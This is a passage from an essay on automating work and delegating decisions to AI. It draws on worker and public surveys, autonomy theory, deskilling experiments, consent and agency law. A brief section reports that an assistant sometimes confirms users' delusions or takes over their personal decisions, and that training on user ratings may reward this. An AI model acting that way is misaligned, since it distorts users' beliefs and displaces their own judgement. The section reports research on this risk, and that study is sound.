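In the parole example, a prisoner, a judge and a crime victim could each have good reason to want something different. People also disagree about automating more ordinary work. In one large American survey, workers said what they wanted for tasks in their own jobs, and in another, the public did the same for jobs that mostly belonged to other people.

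### Workers on their own tasks

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. They asked about 844 computer-based tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Workers first talked about their jobs in a short recorded interview. For each task, they rated how much they enjoyed it and how worried they would be about losing their job if AI could do it. They then answered the main question: if an AI system could do the task completely, "how much do you want it to do it for you?" Answers ran from 1 ("not at all") through 3 ("moderately") to 5 ("entirely").

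Shao and colleagues count an average answer above 3 as a positive attitude, and 46.1% of tasks met that threshold. Strong preferences were less common, with 7.1% of tasks averaging at least 4 and 6.2% averaging 2 or less. Tax preparers gave scheduling appointments the maximum score of 5, while ticket agents gave tracing lost baggage 1.5 and editors gave writing articles 1.6. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks scored above 3. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

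The 46.1% depends heavily on where one draws the line, because 3 means "moderately" and workers would still hand over a task averaging 2.8 to some extent. Workers also disagreed about the same task. Shao and colleagues found that, after allowing for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks explained only about 5% of the variation in answers. Tasks averaged at most about eight ratings each, so a few different respondents could have moved many tasks across the line. The survey is better evidence that workers are divided than that they want any particular task automated.

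*Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) used the same question to study what makes a task unwelcome. The survey asked 202 US workers about 171 tasks, including whether each task felt pointless and whether anything important would change if the worker stopped doing it. Tasks rated one standard deviation more pointless scored 0.39 points higher on the five-point scale for desire for automation. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful but saw less meaning in recording vital signs.

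A task can feel pointless and still be important. Ghia and colleagues warn that such tasks may serve compliance or accountability. A nurse may find record-keeping pointless, for example, but a doctor on the night shift relies on those records. Ghia and colleagues conclude that a reliable AI system could take over such tasks, not that the tasks are unnecessary.

The tasks AI is most likely to affect may not be the ones workers want to lose. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same sample of workers and tasks and found that people associated the more exposed tasks with creativity, happiness and freedom. "Exposed" means that, judging by patents, AI could plausibly do the task or greatly speed it up, so some workers might keep a task they enjoy and do it faster.

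### Where desire meets capability

Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts how well current systems could do each task. They combined the two sets of ratings to sort the tasks into four zones.

| Zone | Do workers want it automated? | Could AI do it in early 2025? | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Light | Yes | Yes | 43.1% |
| Red Light | No | Yes | 31.6% |
| R&D Opportunity | Yes | No | 12.7% |
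| Low Priority | No | No | 12.6% |

The two zones of high desire contain 55.8% of tasks, so they must use a more generous cut-off than the one behind the 46.1%.

To see whether investment follows workers' wishes, Shao and colleagues had a language model match AI start-ups funded by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks their products might serve. The Red Light and Low Priority zones, which hold tasks workers don't want automated, accounted for 41.0% of the matches. They also contain 44.2% of the tasks, so start-ups choosing tasks at random would have done about the same. Start-ups don't seem to either seek out or avoid the tasks workers want automated. *JobBench* (2026) is an attempt to change that. It tests AI agents on 130 tasks in 35 professions, built from the work that people in Shao and colleagues' survey most wanted to delegate.

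The experts' ratings are now badly out of date. In early 2025, the experts thought mathematicians and aerospace engineers were the only occupations whose work mostly required continuous human involvement, and a mathematician in the survey called AI "useless at this moment". Few people would rate mathematics that way now. As AI improves, tasks move from R&D Opportunity to Green Light, and from Low Priority to Red Light. If AI could do all 844 tasks and workers' wishes stayed the same, the Red Light zone would grow from 31.6% to 44.2%, and firms would be able to automate more of the tasks their workers want to keep.

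### How much of a task people want to keep

Many workers want help with a task without giving it up. Shao and colleagues measure this with their Human Agency Scale, which has five levels:

1. H1: the AI agent does the whole task alone.
2. H2: the agent needs a little human input to do its best work.
3. H3: the agent and the person work as equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
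4. H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task.
5. H5: the agent cannot work without continuous human involvement.

H3 was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations (45.2%). Editors were the only group who mostly chose H5. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, and the two groups agreed on 26.9%.

The question asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is partly a question about what works, but Shao and colleagues treat the answers as the level of involvement workers want. An accountant who chose H3 in 2025 might have wanted to hand over the whole task but not trusted the software. Another might have thought the software could do the task alone but still wanted to do half the work. The first accountant would probably change their answer as AI improved, and the second might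 not.

### What the public would allow

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate these two attitudes in *Performance or Principle*, a working paper from October 2025. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, they surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) reports that each person read descriptions of ten randomly chosen occupations and said whether AI should assist with the core tasks or fully automate them, given what it could do at the time. Participants then answered again, imagining AI that outperformed people at those tasks and cost much less.

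A majority supported automating 30% of occupations with current AI and 58% with the better and cheaper AI. Friis and Riley call an objection performance-based if it disappears in the second case. For example, someone who opposes AI accountants because they make mistakes has no reason to oppose accurate ones. A principle-based objection remains however good the AI becomes.

To measure objections of principle, Friis and Riley asked people how far they agreed with seven statements, such as that a job "should remain off-limits to machines" however advanced AI gets. They averaged the answers to give each occupation a repugnance score from 1 to 7. A job counted as morally repugnant to automate if the whole 95% confidence interval around its score was above 4, the midpoint. It counted as permissible if the whole interval was below 4, and as ambivalent if the interval included 4.

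About 12% of occupations were repugnant to automate. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post about the paper, lists clergy at 5.91, childcare workers at 5.86, and marriage and family therapists at 5.64. Administrative law judges scored 5.62, and file clerks, at the low end, scored 2.17. Much of the public apparently shares Weizenbaum's objection to machine therapy, at least as a first reaction.

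Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance is about performance, but their figures include a large group of jobs that this doesn't explain. Even with better and cheaper AI, about 42% of occupations lacked majority support, and the repugnant ones account for at most 12 percentage points of that. For the other 30% of occupations, people may have doubted that AI would really be better, worried about the workers, or had milder objections of principle. Each occupation had only about 25 raters, so the confidence intervals are wide, and a larger survey would probably move some jobs out of the ambivalent group.

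Asking about whole occupations also hides distinctions people make within them. Downes and colleagues interviewed academics and communications professionals about their own use of AI, and many had rules of the form "A but not B". One academic would use it to get key points for a lecture but not to write the whole lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". Similarly, a churchgoer who is horrified by the idea of an AI priest might not mind if software drew up the flower rota.

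### Moral opposition to AI

Psychologists have looked more closely at people who oppose AI on principle. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint reporting four studies, begins with US news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Those about AI used moral language about as much as those about vaccines and genetically modified food, both of which have well-known moral opponents.

The next two studies surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% opposed it outright. Most of these opponents said that benefits would not change their minds, that the amount of use made no difference, and that it would be wrong everywhere. They still usually defended their position with practical arguments. In the fourth study, the researchers went back to some participants 75 and 573 days later and gave them a task in which using AI would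 help. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moral opposition used AI 42% less.

People who were more negative about one use of AI also tended to be more negative about the others, as if each person had one general view of AI. This is compatible with Friis and Riley's finding that reactions vary enormously between jobs. One person may be more hostile than another to every use of AI, while both mind an AI priest much more than an AI file clerk.

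Fixing AI's mistakes won't persuade someone who cites them as a reason to oppose it but would oppose it anyway. That person isn't necessarily being unreasonable. Most people who oppose child labour would not change their minds if it turned out to be very profitable, and few of us would think less of them for it. In the preprint *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), first author Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that principled opposition to AI could be reasonable and asks whether it is. Defending a principle takes an argument, which a survey of how many people hold it can't provide.

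### What preferences are evidence of

What people want doesn't settle what should be automated, and neither does what machines can do. People may want something because they are misinformed, and most of Friis and Riley's respondents had probably never seen AI do the jobs they rated. People may also be protecting themselves. In Shao and colleagues' survey, those who worried more about losing their job tended to want less automation.

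Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* describes a study of more than 10,000 people in 20 countries, whose fears about AI doctors, judges and journalists varied a lot between countries. Courts differ, so a machine judge may be more dangerous in one country than another, but some of the variation probably comes from what people are used to.

People may adjust their wishes to what they expect to get. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and asked how large a guaranteed income would persuade them to stop working. Those who thought AI was more likely to take over their job would accept a smaller income. Some of them may have been settling for what they thought they could get, but Jacobs cannot tell which attitude causes the other.

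Still, preferences are good evidence about harm, because part of the harm of losing a task is that the person minds losing it. An editor knows better than an economist whether writing makes the rest of the job bearable. Jacobs found that most people would leave their job if they still received their full salary, but a fifth would stay even if they were offered 120% of it to leave. For at least that fifth, their old salary would not make up for losing the job.

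Preferences are weaker evidence about consent. If most people find an AI priest repugnant, a bishop has good reason to doubt that a congregation would agree to one. But a patient hasn't consented to treatment by a machine just because 60% of survey respondents approve of it.

### When worker, employer and customer disagree

Ticket agents strongly wanted to keep tracing lost bags themselves. An airline might want to automate the work to save money, while passengers mostly want their bags back. If software finds bags sooner, the passengers' preference should usually win, because finding bags is the purpose of the task. The agents' preference is a reason to offer them other work they would enjoy, but hardly a reason to keep passengers waiting. It may also be a warning that the software is not as good as the airline thinks, if the agents know that many bags turn up only because someone rings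 a friend at another airport.

Workers sometimes want to automate a task when the people it affects have reason to be careful. Court clerks gave a score of 4.33 to automating the task of telling people when to appear in court. If the software gives someone the wrong date, that person may face arrest. The clerk's boredom is a good reason to look for software, but the risk to the person summoned should determine how reliable it has to be.

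The worker's preference matters most when customers don't care how the work gets done. Graphic designers gave a score of 1.71 to preparing illustrations and rough sketches. If the client would be equally happy with an AI sketch and the saving is small, the designer's loss may be the largest effect of automating the work.

An employer pays for the work and can normally decide how to organise it. Its preference is good evidence about its own costs but not about the effects on everyone else, as in the example of the invented phone line. Employers who ignore their staff may also fail to get what they want. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) reports that 29% of employees in an April survey admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI strategy. The figure calls for some caution because Writer, which co-ran the survey, sells AI to businesses, and because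 the survey counted using unapproved AI tools as sabotage. Some of these employees apparently wanted different AI rather than less of it.

Members of the public often have less at stake than any of these people. Someone who finds machine therapy repugnant can refuse it, but someone who has waited months for a therapist should have more say over their own treatment than people who object to it. The public's reaction is therefore a better reason to keep human therapists available than to forbid machine therapy. It should carry more weight in deciding whether to automate the work of administrative law judges, who exercise power on the public's behalf over people who cannot go elsewhere.

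Letting public feeling decide which jobs to protect would also favour some workers over others. Friis and Riley found that the occupations where people resist AI tend to pay more and employ a disproportionate share of white workers and women. Hardly anyone minds automating a file clerk's job. Yet Jacobs found that people at all income levels are about equally likely to value their work for more than money, so the clerk may lose as much as a therapist would.

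## What a person gains and loses by letting a system decide

A file clerk has little say when an employer automates the filing, but people who let software choose their electricity tariff or answer their messages hand over the decision themselves. Whether they lose anything by doing so depends partly on what we mean by autonomy.

Autonomy can mean making your own choices, or it can mean living by your own values, whoever makes the individual choices. Suppose Ines wants renewable electricity but has stayed with a coal-burning supplier for six years because she hates comparing tariffs. If she lets an assistant move her to the cheapest renewable tariff each year, she makes fewer choices but lives more by her values. Her neighbour Paul is autonomous only in the first sense, since he chooses every video he watches but keeps watching until two in the morning and regrets it every week.

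*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) builds on the second sense of autonomy. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. By this definition, deferring to someone else is not disempowering in itself, and neither is losing a skill, as when a sailor who has GPS forgets how to navigate by the stars. But Ines would not count as disempowered either if an assistant ran her whole life exactly as she would have wished. Most people would feel that she had lost something, so the first sense of autonomy seems to matter too.

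### Time, better results and relief

The simplest reason to delegate is to save time, but the system may also choose better. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Everyone played one game with each of three kinds of AI help: an adviser that suggested offers, a coach that commented on the player's own offers, and a delegate that made the offers itself. The same model powered all three, and players could always ignore its help.

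The adviser was the favourite of 44% of players, while only 19% preferred the delegate. Yet the groups' total gains rose significantly only when players could use the delegate. With the adviser and the coach, players often changed or ignored the model's proposals, and the trades again resembled those people make unaided. Players who delegated also seemed to do better individually, though the evidence is weaker.

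The experimenters had told each player what every chip was worth, so nobody had to work out what they wanted. Choosing an electricity tariff is a bit like this, because Ines can state her aim in a sentence. To decide whether to move closer to her brother, she would have to work out what she wants.

Delegation can also spare people choices they dislike. In *Forcing People To Choose Is Paternalistic* (2017), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a taxi driver who asks a passenger which route to take to the airport. Sunstein calls the question "a kind of mental tax". Many passengers would rather not answer it, since knowing the way is the driver's job.

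### Sunstein's case for choosing not to choose

Sunstein had set out the general argument in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014). It goes roughly like this:

1. People often prefer not to choose, because they are busy, lack the knowledge or find the choice unpleasant.
2. Paternalism means overriding what people want for their own good.
3. Someone who makes people choose for their own good overrides their wish not to.
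4. So forcing people to choose can be paternalistic.

Opposing delegation in the name of autonomy is awkward because some people choose to delegate. If Ines has thought about it and wants the assistant to pick her tariff, a law that made her pick it herself would override her choice to protect her ability to choose. Sunstein objects to requiring people to choose, but not to asking them to choose when they can decline and take a default, which he thinks is often a good arrangement.

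Sunstein argues that whether a person should choose depends largely on the costs of deciding and the costs of errors. Suppose Ines needs three hours to compare tariffs, values her time at 15 euros an hour, and ends up with a tariff that costs 20 euros a year more than the best one. Choosing costs her 65 euros, including her time. If the assistant's choice is 40 euros worse than the best, she should delegate, even though she would have chosen a better tariff herself.

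One objection is that companies may create or profit from a person's wish not to choose. Ines may hate comparing tariffs because suppliers have made them confusing, and if the assistant's maker earns commission from one of those suppliers, it profits from her reluctance. Sunstein is still right that forcing her to choose burdens her, but simplifying the tariffs might be better than either forcing her to choose or letting the assistant decide.

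Another objection comes from John Stuart Mill. Sunstein argues against compulsory choice using Mill's principle that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. But Mill also denied that people could sell themselves into slavery, because he thought freedom does not include the freedom to give it up. Few delegations resemble slavery, but the objection suggests a limit to Sunstein's argument, which is much stronger for a choice that Ines can take back next month than for one she gives up for good.

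The calculation also treats choosing only as a loss. If Ines enjoyed comparing tariffs, the three hours would be a gain. In experiments, many people give up money to make a decision themselves.

### What people pay to keep control

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) paired participants as principals and agents. Whoever held the right to decide chose a project and how much costly effort to put into it. More effort made success more likely. Each principal stated the minimum effort they would require from the agent to hand over the decision. At that level, delegating the decision should have been as attractive as keeping it.

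Keeping the decision and delegating it each amounted to a lottery, with known chances of winning known sums. Later in the experiment, the principals put a value on both lotteries when nobody had a decision to make. Someone who cared only about the money would have valued them equally. On average, principals valued the lottery from delegating about 17% more, which means they had demanded better odds before they would give up the decision. Some of them may have liked having power over the agent, whose pay also depended on the choice.

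In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants could win 20 dollars by betting either that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would answer a different one correctly. They had already estimated how likely each was. By her own estimates, a participant who gave herself a 50% chance and her partner 54% would win 80 cents less on average if she bet on herself.

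Participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of the choices, compared with the 56.4% that would have maximised their winnings given what they believed. The average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to stay in control, a premium that the 2012 working-paper version of *The Control Premium* puts at $0.62 to $1.19. It also reports that the most common premium was zero, that more than a quarter of participants had a positive one, and that some preferred to bet on their partner.

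The experiment measured beliefs separately, so overconfidence does not explain the premium. The reason someone keeps a decision matters for judging whether she would be better off delegating it. If she keeps it because she overrates herself, she is making a mistake, and better information would help her. But if she keeps it because she likes deciding, she may be spending 80 cents on something she values.

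Both experiments measured control against another person, and people may feel differently about software. *Don't patronize me!*, an article about experiments on people's wish to make their own decisions, cites Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey as finding that people refuse to use algorithms that predict far better than they do, unless they can adjust the result a little. If a small adjustment is enough, a designer could often give people most of the benefit of delegating without making them feel shut out. This would be less reassuring if the adjustment gave people a feeling of control but made no real difference to the result.

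### Finding out what one wants

Acemoglu gives a reason to keep deciding besides enjoying it. In *Two Models for Agentic AI* (Project Syndicate, March 2025; quoted here from the Gulf Times reprint), he prefers AI that advises people to AI that acts for them. He argues that much of what people do is "about discovery" rather than working out the best course of action. People who never decide would have fewer chances to discover what they care about.

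Suppose Ines is looking for a new job and tells an assistant that she wants a higher salary. If she read the advertisements herself, she might notice that she keeps returning to badly paid ones at a botanical garden. An assistant that applied only to the best-paid jobs would follow her instructions, but she would never notice her interest in the garden. This argument for doing the search oneself is weaker for electricity tariffs, because few people learn anything important about themselves by comparing them.

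An agent that learns from past behaviour can limit a person to what she has chosen before. Say Ines's assistant plans her dinners and keeps ordering lamb because she often ordered it herself. She eats what arrives, and the assistant counts each dinner as further evidence that she likes lamb. If she has slowly gone off it, or would have loved something she has never tried, the record won't show it. The assistant may predict her accurately partly because it has stopped her from changing.

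People also get stuck in habits without software. If Ines used to cook the same nine dinners, an assistant that tried something new one evening in ten would teach her more about her tastes than she was learning alone. A failed experiment does more harm with a job than with a dinner, so a designer who wants to please users has a reason to avoid experiments in the decisions where a person's preferences matter most.

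Acemoglu also worries about bargaining. He expects agents, which don't get nervous as people do, to refuse every compromise, so that deals collapse and everyone loses, including the people who delegated. In Zhu and colleagues' game, however, the agents made offers that suited both sides, and players who were not using the AI gained 21.6% more when others delegated. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one stylised game, and a company could train its agent to bargain much harder.

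### Skills that fade

The fear that people will lose skills they stop practising is easier to test. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the first, some participants could ask an AI assistant for the answers to 12 fraction problems. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for a control group that had worked alone throughout.

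That gap is probably exaggerated. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 people from the control group but only 6 from the AI group, presumably because weaker participants in the AI group could get correct answers from the assistant. In the second experiment, they tested everyone's skill beforehand instead, and the gap was smaller, at 71% against 77%.

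How people used the assistant seems to have mattered more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, 61% of those with the assistant said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had done about equally well on the initial test, but people chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the difference.

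The AI group had probably missed some practice and may have become less willing to struggle, since people don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes. In the first experiment, they also skipped more of the final problems (20% against 11%), but in the second the difference was too small to be reliable. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with logic puzzles, in which participants who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. However, it links later skill more closely to how much people had reasoned for themselves than to how often they had asked for help.

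There is similar evidence for professional skills. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice programmers. Those who had AI help understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that assistants which hold back the answer and ask guiding questions can prevent such losses, but studies had not yet shown that people learn more with them than with no AI.

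These were all learners or people doing unfamiliar puzzles. The best-known evidence on experts comes from four Polish endoscopy centres. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the study, in which Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, the figure was 22.4%.

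*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the objections to the claim that doctors lost skill after using AI. The patients seen before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, although one would expect it to if the doctors had lost skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, then followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients in the first phase and 27.2% in the last, a difference well within chance.

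The Norwegian result makes rapid deskilling look less likely but doesn't rule it out. The study had so few doctors and patients that its figures are statistically compatible with a fall to about 23%. Neither study can show what happens to doctors who use AI for ten years, or to trainees who have never worked without it.

Losing a skill does not always leave a person worse off. In *Toward an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher finds some worries about AI assistants legitimate but none decisive. He thinks it matters whether we value a mental task for itself or only for what it produces. If Ines needs fractions only to halve a recipe, she loses little by letting her phone do them, as long as it works. But if she uses software to check her business's accounts, she still needs the skill to notice its mistakes.

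### Moral skill and achievement

People need moral skills almost everywhere, such as judging when to be blunt or how to help someone without humiliating them. They learn these skills through practice, which includes making mistakes. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that if technology takes over the situations that provide this practice, people may never develop the skills on which good character depends. She calls this "moral deskilling", and her examples include automated weapons and robots that provide care.

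If Ines's assistant writes to her brother after every quarrel, the messages may be kinder than hers would have been. But she will get less practice at apologising, and she will have to manage without the assistant when he comes to dinner. Vallor thinks technology could also improve moral skills. An assistant could, for example, ask Ines how her brother might read a message she has written. The argument about moral deskilling is plausible, but it isn't yet a finding, because nobody has measured the effect as directly as Liu and colleagues measured performance on fractions.

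A person can lose an achievement while keeping the skill behind it. An experienced climber who takes a helicopter to the summit can still climb, but hasn't climbed the mountain. Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021) that automation can produce good results for which no person deserves much credit. They see this as the reverse of a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm.

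Delegating part of a task doesn't have to remove the achievement if the person still does the difficult part. A film director can be proud of a film without operating the camera, and someone who plans a garden can be proud of it even if software orders the plants. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 US adults about 45 everyday and work situations, people who worried more about losing personal fulfilment wanted less automation. Many were happy for AI to do much of a task if they kept the final decision. Keeping that decision protects their control, but someone who only approves a finished poem hasn't achieved much.

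### What people hand over in conversation

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for signs of these losses in real use. They had a language model classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Because a single conversation rarely reveals what someone values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment rather than whether it happened. They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

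| What the assistant could distort | A severe case | How often severe | Ratings where there was potential | Ratings where it seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | It confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | The user leaves moral judgements to it across the board | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions in many areas of life to it | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

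The frequencies come from Anthropic's own summary of the research. In that summary, mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

Some users asked for help with romantic messages 50 or 100 times in one conversation. They appeared to send whatever Claude wrote and to follow its instructions, such as waiting three or four hours before replying. A few came back with regrets, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their values in this way in 0.018% of conversations. The true figure is probably higher, because people who regret a message rarely return to say so.

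Potential for harm is very different from actual harm. Sharma and colleagues point out that a patient's relationship with a doctor also has this potential, because the doctor controls both the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. The users also mostly asked for what they got. Anthropic's description of them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency is accurate, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which makes the assistant.

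The ratings are the most worrying part. Sunstein's argument relies on people's wish not to choose, and these users apparently liked having Claude choose for them. Ratings dropped when users acted on the result and showed signs of regret, but stayed high when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A thumbs up is therefore poor evidence that letting Claude decide served someone's values, and a company that trains its assistant on such ratings may teach it to decide too much for people. Sharma and colleagues also consider a more innocent explanation, that many people like to defer.

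### Harmless and costly handovers

How much a person loses by letting a system make a decision depends mainly on whether the choice expresses who they are, whether they can reverse it, and whether they need the same skill elsewhere.

| What Ines hands over | Does the choice express her? | Can she reverse it? | Does she need the skill elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity tariff | Only her wish for renewable power, which she has stated | Yes, at the next switch | Hardly |
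| Weeknight dinners | A little | Yes, the next day | Yes, if she cooks for friends |
| Business accounts | No | Usually, if she spots the mistake in time | Yes, to check the software |
| Messages to her brother | Yes | Not once he has read them | Yes, with everyone she knows |

The answers depend on the person. A keen cook would lose much more than Ines by handing over the dinners. If Ines had to write to her brother's wife in a language she speaks badly, the assistant might express her thoughts better than she could, provided she told it what she wanted to say.

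Reversing a decision is also different from taking back the power to decide. Ines can easily cancel one lamb dinner, but after five years of having her dinners chosen for her, she may no longer know what she likes or how to cook it. A flat-hunting agent that signs a lease creates the opposite problem, because she can dismiss the agent the same day but still owe a year's rent.

Ines could try something like the third phase of the Norwegian trial by switching the assistant off for a week now and then. If she can still do the task but finds it boring, she has probably lost little. If she can't answer her brother without help, she will find out while she can still do something about it.

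## What counts as consent to being decided for

If Ines can switch her assistant off, she can also take back the permission she gave it. That is one of five conditions that permission usually has to meet before it counts as valid consent:

- She knows what she is agreeing to and what the main risks are.
- She chooses freely, without threats or deception, and has an acceptable alternative.
- She is competent, meaning that she can understand and weigh the choice.
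- She knows the scope of her consent, so everyone can tell what it covers.
- She can withdraw it.

Doctors, researchers and courts use versions of this list, and data protection law has its own. A patient's consent to a hernia repair can meet all five conditions fairly easily, because the surgeon can describe a particular operation and its risks. When Ines lets an assistant do her household shopping, neither she nor the assistant's maker knows what it will buy next March. The conditions on information and scope are the hardest to meet here, because both concern decisions nobody has thought of yet.

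The other conditions can weaken over time. Ines may be competent when she signs up at 60 but not at 80. If shops stop serving customers who have no assistant, she will no longer have an acceptable alternative. She can always cancel, but after many years she may find it hard to manage without the assistant.

People can consent to decisions they can't foresee, as they do when they hire a lawyer. They can know in advance who will decide, what that person is trying to achieve and how much is at stake. With a limit of 100 euros a week, Ines knows the most she can lose, even if she can't predict any of the purchases. The more kinds of things an assistant may do, the less her agreement to the arrangement shows that she agreed to any one of them.

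### One action, a class of actions, or everything

| What Ines approves | What she knows beforehand | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each purchase | The item, the price and the seller | She gets so many requests that she stops reading them |
| A class of purchases, such as train tickets under 80 euros | The kind of purchase and the most that one can cost | A purchase fits the description but not her purpose, or small purchases add up |
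| Whatever the household needs | Who is deciding, and roughly what for | She finds out what she agreed to only afterwards |

Approving each purchase gives the best evidence of consent, as long as approval fatigue has not set in. Approving a class of purchases saves time, but a class is harder to define than it seems. With a limit of 80 euros a ticket, an assistant could buy 30 tickets in a month and spend 2,400 euros without breaking the rule. Ines also needs a limit on the total, and probably an end date. She hasn't said whether the assistant may buy a non-refundable ticket for a trip she is only considering.

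With open-ended delegation, Ines consents to a decision maker rather than to particular decisions. That can be reasonable with a husband she has known for 20 years and who shares the bills. With software, much depends on what she can find out and undo afterwards. If the assistant sends her a weekly list of purchases and she can return most of them, her objections will gradually clarify what she permits. Without a list or a right of return, her original "yes" is weak evidence that she accepted a purchase that surprises her.

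### What the law expects of a human agent

Courts have long had to decide when one person's choices bind another. Deborah DeMott, a law professor at Duke University, was the Reporter, or lead drafter, of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of US agency law. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, she explains that agency requires both sides to agree. The principal agrees that the agent will act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees to do so.

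Say Ines asks her friend Karim to buy her a used car for up to 9,000 euros. He has actual authority for any purchase he reasonably believes she wants, given what she has said or shown him. That probably covers a red estate car for 8,500 euros, although she never mentioned a colour or body type. If he knows she can drive only automatics, a manual is outside his authority however cheap it is. Agency law therefore already allows for decisions the principal didn't foresee, but it requires the agent to interpret her instructions sensibly.

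Apparent authority protects the seller. It exists when a third party reasonably believes that an agent has authority, and that belief traces to something the principal said or did. DeMott describes a 1917 case in which Thomas Edison's company hired singers to perform alongside its recordings, to show how accurate the recordings were. The company had told its agent to promise payment only out of each recital's revenue. The agent promised unconditional payment, which was normal in the music business, and the court held the company to that promise.

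In a 2006 case, a man ordered old railway cars for scrap, using an email address at a company whose office he shared. His cheque for about $116,000 bounced. The seller sued the company and lost, because an email address shows some connection with a company but not the power to commit it to a large purchase.

Apparent authority can bind a principal to something they never agreed to, if they led someone else to rely on the agent's appearance of authority. The rule is about who should bear a loss, which is a separate question from whether the principal consented.

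An agent also owes the principal loyalty. Karim may take 300 euros from the dealer for choosing one of its cars only if Ines knows about it and agrees. If he spends 9,600 euros and she keeps the car, knowing what he did, she ratifies the purchase, and the law treats it as if she had authorised it beforehand. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* reports a limit on ratification from a case about an unlawful advertising text. The court held that the defendants could not have ratified the message because the firm that sent it was not their agent.

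Ines can revoke Karim's authority by telling him, though a dealer who hasn't heard may still be able to rely on it. Under the old common law, an agent's authority ended automatically when the principal lost mental capacity, so people could not appoint someone to act for them if they developed dementia. DeMott notes that every US jurisdiction now lets a competent person grant "durable" authority in writing, which survives that loss. An assistant that keeps shopping after Ines loses capacity has similar authority in practice, but she may never have considered whether she wanted that.

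### Why software is a tool in law

DeMott denies that a computer program can be a legal agent, because it is not a person and cannot hold rights or owe duties. However capable it is, a program has the same legal standing as a typewriter or a fax machine, whereas even a child too young to make a binding contract of their own can make one on an adult's behalf. Software can therefore be an agent in the ordinary sense while legally being its user's instrument.

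The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for US states, uses the term "electronic agent", but DeMott points out that its official commentary calls such a program a tool. Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer. In the Massachusetts Legislature's version, *Section 14* allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. Ines's assistant could deal with a shop's software and commit her to a purchase while she slept.

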